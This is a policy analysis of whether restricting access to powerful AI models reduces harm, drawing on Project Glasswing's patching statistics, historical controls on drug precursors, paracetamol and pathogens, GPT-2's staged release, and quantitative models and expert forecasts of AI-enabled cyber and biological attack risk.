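Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders such a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from 22 May, said the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

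According to the report, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. That is good evidence of a gain, although part of the increase could come from a more thorough search. For most partners, the report gives the number of flaws found but not the number fixed.

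More detailed figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anyone can read this software's code, and volunteers often maintain it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a June note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave totals of 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers and 97 fixed. Anthropic (2026) published newer counts on a public dashboard in November.

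| | Early June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers were patching roughly 100 of these flaws a month. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than three years, far longer than any of the estimated lags. The backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check may be false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide not to fix minor problems. But the dashboard listed nearly 38,000 candidate flaws in total, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

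The slow part is now the work that follows finding a flaw. People have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a report, design a repair and test it. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies that repair their own code can fix vulnerabilities faster. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the November dashboard, although Anthropic did not say how serious the vulnerabilities patched with its tool were. A large part of the defensive benefit may therefore come from staff who can make repairs, and an evaluator who credited all of it to early access to Mythos would overstate *d*.

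### Who counted, and whether users are safer

Most of these counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that the project works. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to do so, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. This custom explains the secrecy in June better than it explains the small number of patches in November.

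Schneier also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he offered no evidence in the post. If he is right, *d* is close to zero, because defenders could have done the same work with models they already had. But the results at Mozilla and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that Mythos did add something.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, so outsiders can check some of its claims. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) did this check in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which could explain some of the gap.

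More troublingly, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know better which parts of the code an attacker can reach. Anyone estimating *d* from Claude's ratings should probably discount the number of serious flaws by almost half. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and those repairs add nothing to *d*.

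Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that companies disclosed far more flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing is consistent with an effect from early access to Mythos, but OpenAI's Daybreak programme was also running and some companies were searching with public models, so the count can't show how much early access contributed.

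A patch protects people only after they install it. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, but gives no installation figures. The delay probably varies a lot. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's repairs should have reached most users fairly quickly. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, which would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have patched the library, but manufacturers still have to send the repair to each device, and some devices may never get it. Researchers could estimate how many systems visible online remain unpatched by scanning the internet for old versions of the software.

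### Restriction or resilience

The Stimson Center's commentary argues that access restrictions divert money and political attention from resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks whatever model the attacker uses. It calls for governments to spend more on patching and secure infrastructure, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also raises the concern that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies.

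The proposed budget cut is a serious problem for anyone who defends restrictions as a way to gain time, because the government would spend less on the work that needs that time. But the commentary does not show that the restrictions caused the cut, or that the money would have gone to resilience without them. AI companies bear most of the cost of identity checks and classifiers, so these measures need not compete with a public cybersecurity budget. Competition for officials' attention is more plausible, though harder to measure.

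Supporters of restriction can reply that resilience takes time to build. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same open-source code while maintainers were still working through their first reports. The commentary concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Leicht, who dislikes restricted access, also expects developers to give defenders a head start, and argues that a better-protected world would need fewer restrictions.

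The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what happens after the first few months. The Glasswing figures give some support to both. Early access led to repairs, but the backlog kept growing because too few people were available to review and fix the flaws. At the recent pace, another month of restriction would allow time for roughly 100 more open-source patches, and paying more maintainers could increase that number. Anthropic has begun supporting an open-source foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports, but the public figures don't show how many extra repairs this has produced.

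In biology, a head start of several months may help less, since no software update can protect people from a virus. Leicht suggests screening the manufacture of biological materials. Sytsma similarly recommends using the time to control the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, because these may remain scarce after the models become common.

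## What do restrictions on other dangerous goods show, and when does the lesson carry over?

Governments have long restricted goods that a few people misuse and many others need, including some materials used to make weapons and drugs. Researchers have evaluated several of these restrictions without a controlled trial. Their findings can help predict the effects of an AI restriction only if the causes of the earlier results are also present in the AI case.

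### A large effect that faded

Producers make the illegal stimulant methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, precursor chemicals that are also ingredients of common cold medicines. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these precursors, and Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied what happened to the drug market and public health in *The War on Drugs*.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months.

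An evaluator who looked only at the lowest point would badly overstate the benefit. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) criticizes an earlier study of US precursor controls for this. Suppose hospital admissions fell by 50% at once, then rose steadily back to their earlier level over 18 months. The average reduction over that time is 25%, so the restriction would have prevented as many admissions as normally occur in 4.5 months. The burden on manufacturers and patients may continue long after that, and Reuter and Caulkins warn that controls that look worthwhile at first may not be in the long run.

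The fall may also have had another cause. Reuter and Caulkins compared methamphetamine with other drugs, which precursor controls should not affect. In the year after the 1995 controls, mentions of methamphetamine in US emergency departments fell by 31% while mentions of other drugs rose by 6%, which is good evidence that the controls had an effect. After similar controls in 1989, mentions of methamphetamine fell by 40%, but mentions of other drugs also fell, by 25%. The US and Colombian governments had just begun an aggressive campaign against cocaine, so the precursor controls probably caused only part of that year's fall in methamphetamine mentions.

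The rise in price is less well established than the fall in admissions. The government series that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no increase in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later reported that prices tripled. A quarterly series could partly hide a spike that ended within four months, but it should still have shown some increase if prices had tripled.

In a passage from their conclusion quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a highly concentrated supply of precursors and doubted that governments could repeat it for drugs with more scattered suppliers. Later controls support this explanation. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states limited retail sales of cold medicines, for instance by making buyers show identification. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the laws' different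 starting dates for a difference-in-differences study. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but found no significant change in consumption as measured by workplace and hospital drug tests. Users apparently got the drug from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

Producers had turned to cold medicines partly because of earlier restrictions. US law first regulated precursors in bulk powder, then larger sales of tablets, but it exempted blister packs, so producers bought those. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each federal rule pushed producers towards whatever source was still unregulated.

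*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examines the Czech Republic, where small producers dominated. It concludes that controls on precursors don't necessarily suppress the methamphetamine market or reduce poisonings, and that organised crime became more involved.

The effects of some controls have lasted longer. Research & Development World describes a study of US and Mexican chemical controls which found that, after a chemical company closed, the number of US methamphetamine users generally stayed below its earlier level from March 2007 until December 2014. Many other things changed during that period, but the large effect again followed the loss of a major supplier.

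### An effect that lasted

Paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in an overdose. In September 1998 the UK limited the number of tablets that shops could sell in one pack. Interviews with people in hospital after an overdose had suggested that many had acted on impulse and taken what they already had at home.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, estimated the effect in England and Wales with an interrupted time series. This method extends the trend from before a policy into the period after it, and compares that projection with what actually happened. It is useful when a policy covers a whole country and leaves no comparison group. The basic model is

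**outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change**

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the original trend. The variable "after" is 0 before the policy starts and 1 once it does, so *c* measures a sudden step and *d* measures any change in the trend. (These are not the *b* and *d* in the sum for net value.) The estimated effect at any later date is *c* plus *d* times the time since the policy started.

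Suppose a country has 100 incidents in the quarter when a restriction begins, and the number has been falling by one every quarter. Ten quarters later there are 70. The old trend alone would have brought the number down to 90, so the interrupted time series gives an estimate of 20 incidents prevented that quarter. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 30.

Hawton and colleagues used 23 quarters of data from before the law and 45 from after it. They estimated that there were an average of 17 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning a quarter than projected (95% interval 9 to 25), counting deaths that coroners recorded as suicide or as having undetermined intent. That is a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years, with an interval of about 400 to 1,100. Deaths had been rising before the law, and when the researchers assumed that this rise would have stopped anyway, the estimated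 reduction was 35%.

A 43% reduction over 11¼ years prevents as many deaths as the old trend would have produced in about 58 months. The equivalent figure for hospital admissions in the stylised methamphetamine example is 4.5 months. The initial falls were similar in size, so nearly all of the difference comes from how long the effects lasted.

The main doubt is about timing, because new packs had begun to appear around January 1998, nine months before the law. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting date to that January, the overall reduction remained significant but the sudden drop disappeared. The sudden drop is important because few other causes would have taken effect in exactly the same quarter. A gradual decline has more possible explanations, including hospital treatment, which was improving throughout the period.

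Deaths from other drug poisonings also fell, by 25%, but without a sudden drop. Adjusting for that fall barely changed the paracetamol estimate. But in an earlier analysis, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues compared the fall in paracetamol deaths, from a yearly average of 212 to 154, with trends in other fatal poisonings. They found little evidence that the regulations were responsible. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, wrote that readers could be forgiven for finding this puzzling. Gunnell later co-wrote the Hawton study, so the two favourable readings are not fully independent. Scotland had the same law, but the benefits did not appear there, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*.

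Smaller packs probably did save lives in England and Wales, although the true reduction in deaths could well be below 43%. Hospital visits for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not decline, but the same research group had found that the overdoses became smaller. So the law seems to have reduced how much people had at hand in a crisis rather than how often they overdosed. Hawton and colleagues could not measure whether some people switched to other methods, but suicides by all methods also fell, which makes a large switch unlikely.

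A person could have got around the pack limit by planning ahead, but it seems to have worked because many of the people it was meant to protect did not plan ahead.

### A cost to research

US laws passed in 2001 and 2002 tightened the rules for research on pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons, and limited which scientists could work with them. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus to see whether the laws had harmed this research.

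After 2002 the field had more papers, more researchers and more newcomers, but government funding had also risen, and each dollar seemed to produce less. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that the average number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 before 2002 to 3 afterwards (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* reports a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research.

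The laws probably did not cause all of this. Funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a sudden increase tends to produce fewer papers per dollar at first, because universities have to build laboratories and train staff before they can publish. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the researchers included Klebsiella, another type of bacteria, as a control. That helps rule out changes affecting all of microbiology, such as rising salaries, but it can't separate the effects of the new rules from those of the new money, because both affected research on the same pathogens at about the same time.

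The study still shows how the choice of measure can mislead. An official who counted only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by counting researchers with vetted access and ignoring how much longer each project takes.

A publication count also can't show whether the laws prevented an attack, or what the lost research would have achieved. *Pathogen Security* reports a concern from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that such rules could slow work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological weapons. In the sum for AI restrictions, a slowdown like this would reduce *d*, the lasting value of defences, as well as being a loss to the researchers.

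### Reasoning from the supply chain

There are even fewer outcomes to study for home-made bombs. Attacks on the scale of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing are so rare in the United States that officials would learn almost nothing from comparing the number of attacks before and after a new control.

For *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a National Academies committee ranked the chemicals that people can use to make explosives, traced how each moves through American commerce, and compared the economic and security trade-offs of different controls. *Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed* (2017), an announcement of the findings, reports that retail sales were a substantial vulnerability and that federal regulations had not focused on them. The committee recommended more oversight of these sales, especially online.

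A supply-chain analysis can reveal gaps that nobody monitors and points where one control would cover many buyers. But it doesn't measure how many attacks a control would prevent, which depends on whether attackers who can't buy a chemical in a shop would give up, steal it or use another one. Methamphetamine producers, for example, repeatedly found another source. The analysis is therefore more useful for choosing between controls than for showing that any of them is worth imposing.

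Officials deciding about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 were in much the same position as this committee. They had evidence of what the model could do and could reason about who might obtain it, but they had no record of attacks from which to calculate the effect of restricting access.

### What has to match

The result of restricting one good applies to another only if both have the features that produced it. The size of the effect is especially unlikely to carry over if the two goods have different kinds of users.

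Suppose smaller packs prevent 60% of the harm from impulsive acts and 5% of the harm from planned ones. If impulsive acts account for 70% of the total harm, the overall reduction is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5%. These percentages are invented to come close to the paracetamol estimate of 43%. Now suppose an AI restriction prevents the same share of each kind of harm as the smaller packs do, but impulsive acts account for only 10% of the total. The overall reduction is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5%, so an official who assumed that the 43% would carry over would overestimate the benefit about fourfold.

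The following comparison covers six features that could change the result. The last column describes an open-weight model after its release.

| | Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Paracetamol packs | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | No, production takes a large industrial plant | No | Not the model itself, though distillation can reproduce some abilities | Yes, at almost no cost |
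| Are there substitutes? | Yes, but producers took months to find them | Yes, but many people in a crisis did not seem to look for them | Rival models, sometimes at once | Further copies, at once |
| How many suppliers? | A few large ones | Many shops under one national rule | One developer and its cloud partners | Anyone who has a copy |
| Do harmful users plan? | Producers do | Often not | Some do | Some do |
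| How many users are legitimate? | Most buyers of cold medicine | Nearly all | Nearly all | Probably nearly all, but nobody can count them |
| Can the supplier undo a release? | It can stop further sales | It can stop further sales | It can end access for everyone | No |

Even a successful restriction may not be worthwhile if it affects many legitimate users. If there are 10,000 legitimate users for every attacker and a rule does 1 unit of harm to each legitimate user, it has to prevent more than 10,000 units of harm per attacker. A rule could meet that threshold for a model that helps people attack hospitals, but is unlikely to for one that only helps them write slightly better spam.

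### One analogy, two kinds of model

The 1995 precursor case supports restricting a hosted model. The developer resembles one of the large suppliers that methamphetamine producers depended on, and it can cut off all its customers within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If no other model can do the same work, the restriction could plausibly have a large immediate effect. But anyone who uses this case to predict a 50% fall in harm should also expect much of that fall to be reversed as attackers find other models.

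The same analogy fails for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The disruption of 1995 worked because supply was concentrated, but after an open release everyone with a copy is a potential supplier. The retail limits on cold medicines and the Czech controls are closer matches, since the authorities faced many small producers and users could get the drug elsewhere. Even there, the authorities had an advantage, because small producers needed fresh ingredients for every batch, while a model can answer any number of requests without being used up.

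The developer of an open-weight model is its only supplier until it releases the weights. The 1995 case therefore gives some support to delaying release and almost none to banning the model afterwards. A delay would help less if a comparable open model were already available.

The paracetamol case separates the two kinds of model less clearly. A classifier that refuses a request creates a small obstacle, as a smaller pack does. A teenager who wants a fake sexual image of a classmate may give up after a refusal, but only if no unrestricted image model is easy to reach. Open-weight image models that run on a phone remove the obstacle. A very large open-weight language model still leaves one, because the user has to buy or rent expensive hardware. The paracetamol result offers little support for using either restriction against a group that spends months preparing an attack on a power grid.

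Vetted access to hosted models probably hinders research, as the pathogen rules did, because checks and paperwork take up researchers' time. The size of the effect probably differs, since a laboratory that handles anthrax needs secure rooms and approved staff, while a security researcher applying to a vetted AI programme mainly fills in forms and proves their identity. Researchers who download an open-weight model need no approval, so they avoid this burden, but attackers avoid the checks too.

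Pathogens are also the closest match to AI models in that people can copy them. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample, but it needs skilled staff and suitable equipment, and an inspector can visit the building. Someone can copy a model's weights onto a drive at home, so rules that depend on inspecting places would work much less well for AI.

### A guard against convenient cases

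People who already favour or oppose AI restrictions can each find real findings from past cases to support their view. A supporter could cite the paracetamol packs and the lasting fall in methamphetamine use after 2007, while an opponent could cite the retail limits on cold medicines and the Czech controls.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that makes such selection harder. Green, in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, sets out the steps:

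1. Experts list as many analogies to the target situation as they can.
2. They rate how similar each one is to the target.
3. They match the outcome of each analogy with one of the possible outcomes of the target.
4. An administrator derives a forecast from these answers, for example by taking the outcome of the analogy that an expert rated most similar.

The experts don't choose the final forecast, so they have less opportunity to ignore an awkward case once they have listed it.

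Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies by asking experts to predict what the parties in eight real conflicts would decide. Experts who didn't use the method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With the method, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. Working together did not make forecasts more accurate.

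The improvement from 32% to 46% is worthwhile, but more than half the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because experts with more analogies and more experience may have been better forecasters anyway, so asking someone else to write down a second analogy might not raise their accuracy. Few people have direct experience of restricting a dangerous technology, so it is hard to assemble a panel like the most accurate group.

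The test also differed in that its experts chose between a few possible decisions, whereas an evaluator of an access restriction wants to know how large an effect will be and how long it will last. The method could still be used if the administrator first defined outcomes such as "a large effect that lasts more than two years", "a large effect that fades" and "little effect". For a new hosted model without close rivals, the 1995 precursor case is probably the closest match here, which would point to a large effect that fades. For an open-weight model after release, the retail limits point to little effect.

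Administrators should also avoid counting related cases as independent evidence. The methamphetamine results all concern one drug, and producers' responses to earlier rules affected what later rules could achieve, so four such findings deserve less weight than four from unrelated goods.

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* reports a related set of tests in which simulated interaction was right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies. In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict and act out what they would do. For AI restrictions, this could mean asking skilled hackers to play attackers who have lost access to a model, and watching whether they look for a jailbreak, another model or an easier target. The hackers would not have a real attacker's motives, but they might think of a substitute that a panel of policy experts had missed.

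### The cases in California's report

Governments have also used historical analogies to decide how to regulate AI in general. California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing an AI safety bill. The working group that wrote it, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, drew on the history of the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels.

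The internet case concerns early design choices, which can be hard to change once many people depend on a system. In the tobacco and energy cases, companies knew about their products' harm well before they publicly admitted it. The working group used this history to argue for more transparency, independent assessment and whistleblower protection.

These are good cases for that purpose. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was the only public source for most of the evidence about its own product, and tobacco companies showed how badly that can go wrong. The cases are much less useful for deciding who should have access to a model, because none of them includes a measurement of what happened when a government limited who could use a product.

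Tobacco also differs from AI in how it causes harm. It harms people who use it as intended, and there were enough smokers for researchers to detect the damage in health records. The main argument for restricting powerful AI models is that a few people might use them to harm others, perhaps only once. With more disclosure, ordinary statistics would eventually have shown the risk of smoking, but even full disclosure by an AI company might not show how likely a rare attack is.

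The report also points out that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof from a past disaster, but the prediction relied on well-tested physics. No comparable theory predicts how many people would misuse a hacking model, or how many of their attacks existing defences would stop.

The choice of cases favors early action. Governments acted too late on tobacco and fossil fuels, and the internet case is mostly about the harm from putting off problems. A panel following Green and Armstrong's procedure would probably also have listed technologies whose early critics exaggerated the danger. GPT-2 is an obvious candidate from AI.

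### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts, so it released only a small version at first. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

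When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as an example of a company exaggerating the danger of its own product. But the lack of observed misuse before November is weak evidence for that view. The full model might have been harmless, the restriction might have prevented the harm, or people might have misused the smaller versions without anyone noticing.

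Other evidence from the release is more informative. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. By this measure, withholding the full model for the last three months kept back only a small improvement. In August 2019, two students at Brown University published a replica of the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. For anyone who could use the replica, the restriction had lasted about six months.

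The period after November is a better test of the model's danger, because the restriction had ended. Analysts traced no wave of disinformation to GPT-2 in that period. The fears about this model therefore look exaggerated, although text from a language model is hard to trace and some misuse surely went unnoticed.

This does not show that later models are harmless too. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

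| Chance of completing each step | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 28 |
| 90% | 349 |

An observer who had seen only the first model would have seen almost no successes. Raising the chance per step from 50% to 70% adds 27 successes, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 321. Real attacks are more complicated, since people can retry failed steps or do some of them without AI. But the example shows how steady progress on individual tasks can produce a sudden rise in harm, and why a long record of harmless models is little evidence that a much better one will be harmless too.

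The evidence behind the warnings has also changed. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could point to vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. Those findings are much more direct evidence of a dangerous ability than anyone had for GPT-2, though they don't establish how many attacks a general release would have caused.

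Earlier image models are a useful second analogue, because the harm that Kapoor and colleagues examined, sexual images made without consent, did occur. This difference from GPT-2 is consistent with the calculation, since making such an image takes only one or two steps and even a mediocre model can do serious harm. If a model completes each step half the time, a one-step abuse succeeds in 500 of every 1,000 attempts, while the ten-step attack succeeds in about one. An analyst choosing an earlier model as a guide should therefore look for one whose misuse takes about as many steps as the misuse being assessed, not simply the most recent model to cause alarm.

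## What can risk models and expert forecasts add?

When analysts have no outcomes to count and no close precedent, they can break a threat into the steps that lead to harm, estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates. Most of the estimates come from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert judgement, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. AI risk models have a somewhat weaker basis than nuclear ones, because engineers can test a valve thousands of times and no similar test can show how many people would attempt an attack.

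### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a criminal has to get into a company's network, reach its most important systems and then shut them down. If an analyst estimates that each step has a 10% to 50% chance of success, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is between 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. That is a 125-fold range, although the range for each step is only fivefold.

The extremes are unlikely, because all three chances would have to lie at the same end of their ranges. Analysts usually account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. If every value between 10% and 50% is equally likely and the three estimates are unrelated, 90% of the results fall between about 0.6% and 6.7%, which is still a 12-fold range.

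To evaluate a restriction, the analyst runs the calculation with and without it. Suppose access to an AI system raises the chance of completing the first step from 10% to 30%, and a restriction lowers it to 20%. If the other two steps have a 30% chance each, 1,000 attempts produce 27 successful attacks with open access, 18 with the restriction and 9 if nobody has the AI system. The restriction prevents 9 of the 18 added attacks, so *s*, the share of added harm prevented, is 0.5.

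Different values for the other two steps would greatly change the number of attacks but not that share, because they multiply all three totals equally. If each of those steps can lie anywhere between 10% and 50%, the restriction prevents between 1 and 25 attacks per 1,000 attempts. A risk model can therefore give a usable estimate of *s* even when *h*, the harm that access adds, is very uncertain, but only if the steps are independent.

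### When steps share a cause

Steps are independent if attackers who succeed at one are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. In practice, skill helps with all of them. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one attacker in four is skilled and has a 90% chance at each step, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average is 30% at every step, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 2.7%. The true success rate is 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³, or about 18.3%, nearly seven times higher.

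The error can be even larger for the effect of a restriction. If a restriction stops every unskilled attacker at the first step and no skilled ones, the average chance of passing that step falls from 30% to 22.5%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% reduction in successful attacks. The real reduction is 0.4%, because skilled attackers accounted for nearly all the successes.

Analysts can avoid much of this error by modelling skilled and unskilled attackers separately. Two detailed published models do this, one of cyberattacks and one of biological attacks.

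### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They followed a procedure that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form:

1. Choose a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
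2. Split the harm into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is split further with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using threat-intelligence data, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests of AI ability. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
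5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve test tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation to get the expected economic damage per year.

In a Delphi study of one of the nine attacks, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates for all nine attacks. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but they often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, and their estimates had less uncertainty. No outcomes exist to check either set of estimates, so the models' greater confidence doesn't show that they were more accurate.

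The results suggest that the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that systems able to solve every task in the two tests would increase it significantly more. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues had picked only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which makes the count of seven less impressive. The tests are also a poor match for some of the attacks, such as phishing, which depends on deceiving people. Neither test measures that ability.

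Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that every attacker can use all of the AI system's capabilities, so their models leave out access restrictions. The estimated increase is therefore closer to *h* than to the harm a restriction would prevent. Estimating *s* would also require the number of attackers who would lose access and find no substitute, and nobody has that number. An analyst can, however, update the models quickly when a new system is tested. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar shortcut for uplift, predicting it from test scores in the periods between human trials.

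### A model of a biological attack

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths if it does.

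Righetti put the current risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, the estimated risk rises to 1.05% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 12.75%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The two ranges overlap, but this doesn't mean that AI might have no effect in the model, because someone who thinks few people would ever attempt such an attack will give a low figure in both cases. The sevenfold increase is therefore less uncertain than either probability, for the same reason that *s* was easier to estimate than *h* in the invented example.

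When Righetti raised only the graduates' chance of success in the laboratory in the model, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to try increased, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When both increased, expected deaths exceeded 100,000. A single cause could easily raise both, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed.

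Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% a year at present and 0.6% in the AI scenario. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before they answered, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would.

Righetti writes that classifiers and controlled forms of access could reduce the risk substantially, but the model's scenarios estimate the risk before any such measures, so they provide no figure for *s*.

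### The 2025 forecast of biological risk

Researchers can also ask people directly for the final probability, and then how a restriction would change it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives the median expert forecasts in its announcement of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

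| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with restricted weights, protection against jailbreaks and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The measures in the last row remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%. This would be a very high value for *s*, but it is the combined effect of all the measures. Developers would have to keep the weights of leading models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders.

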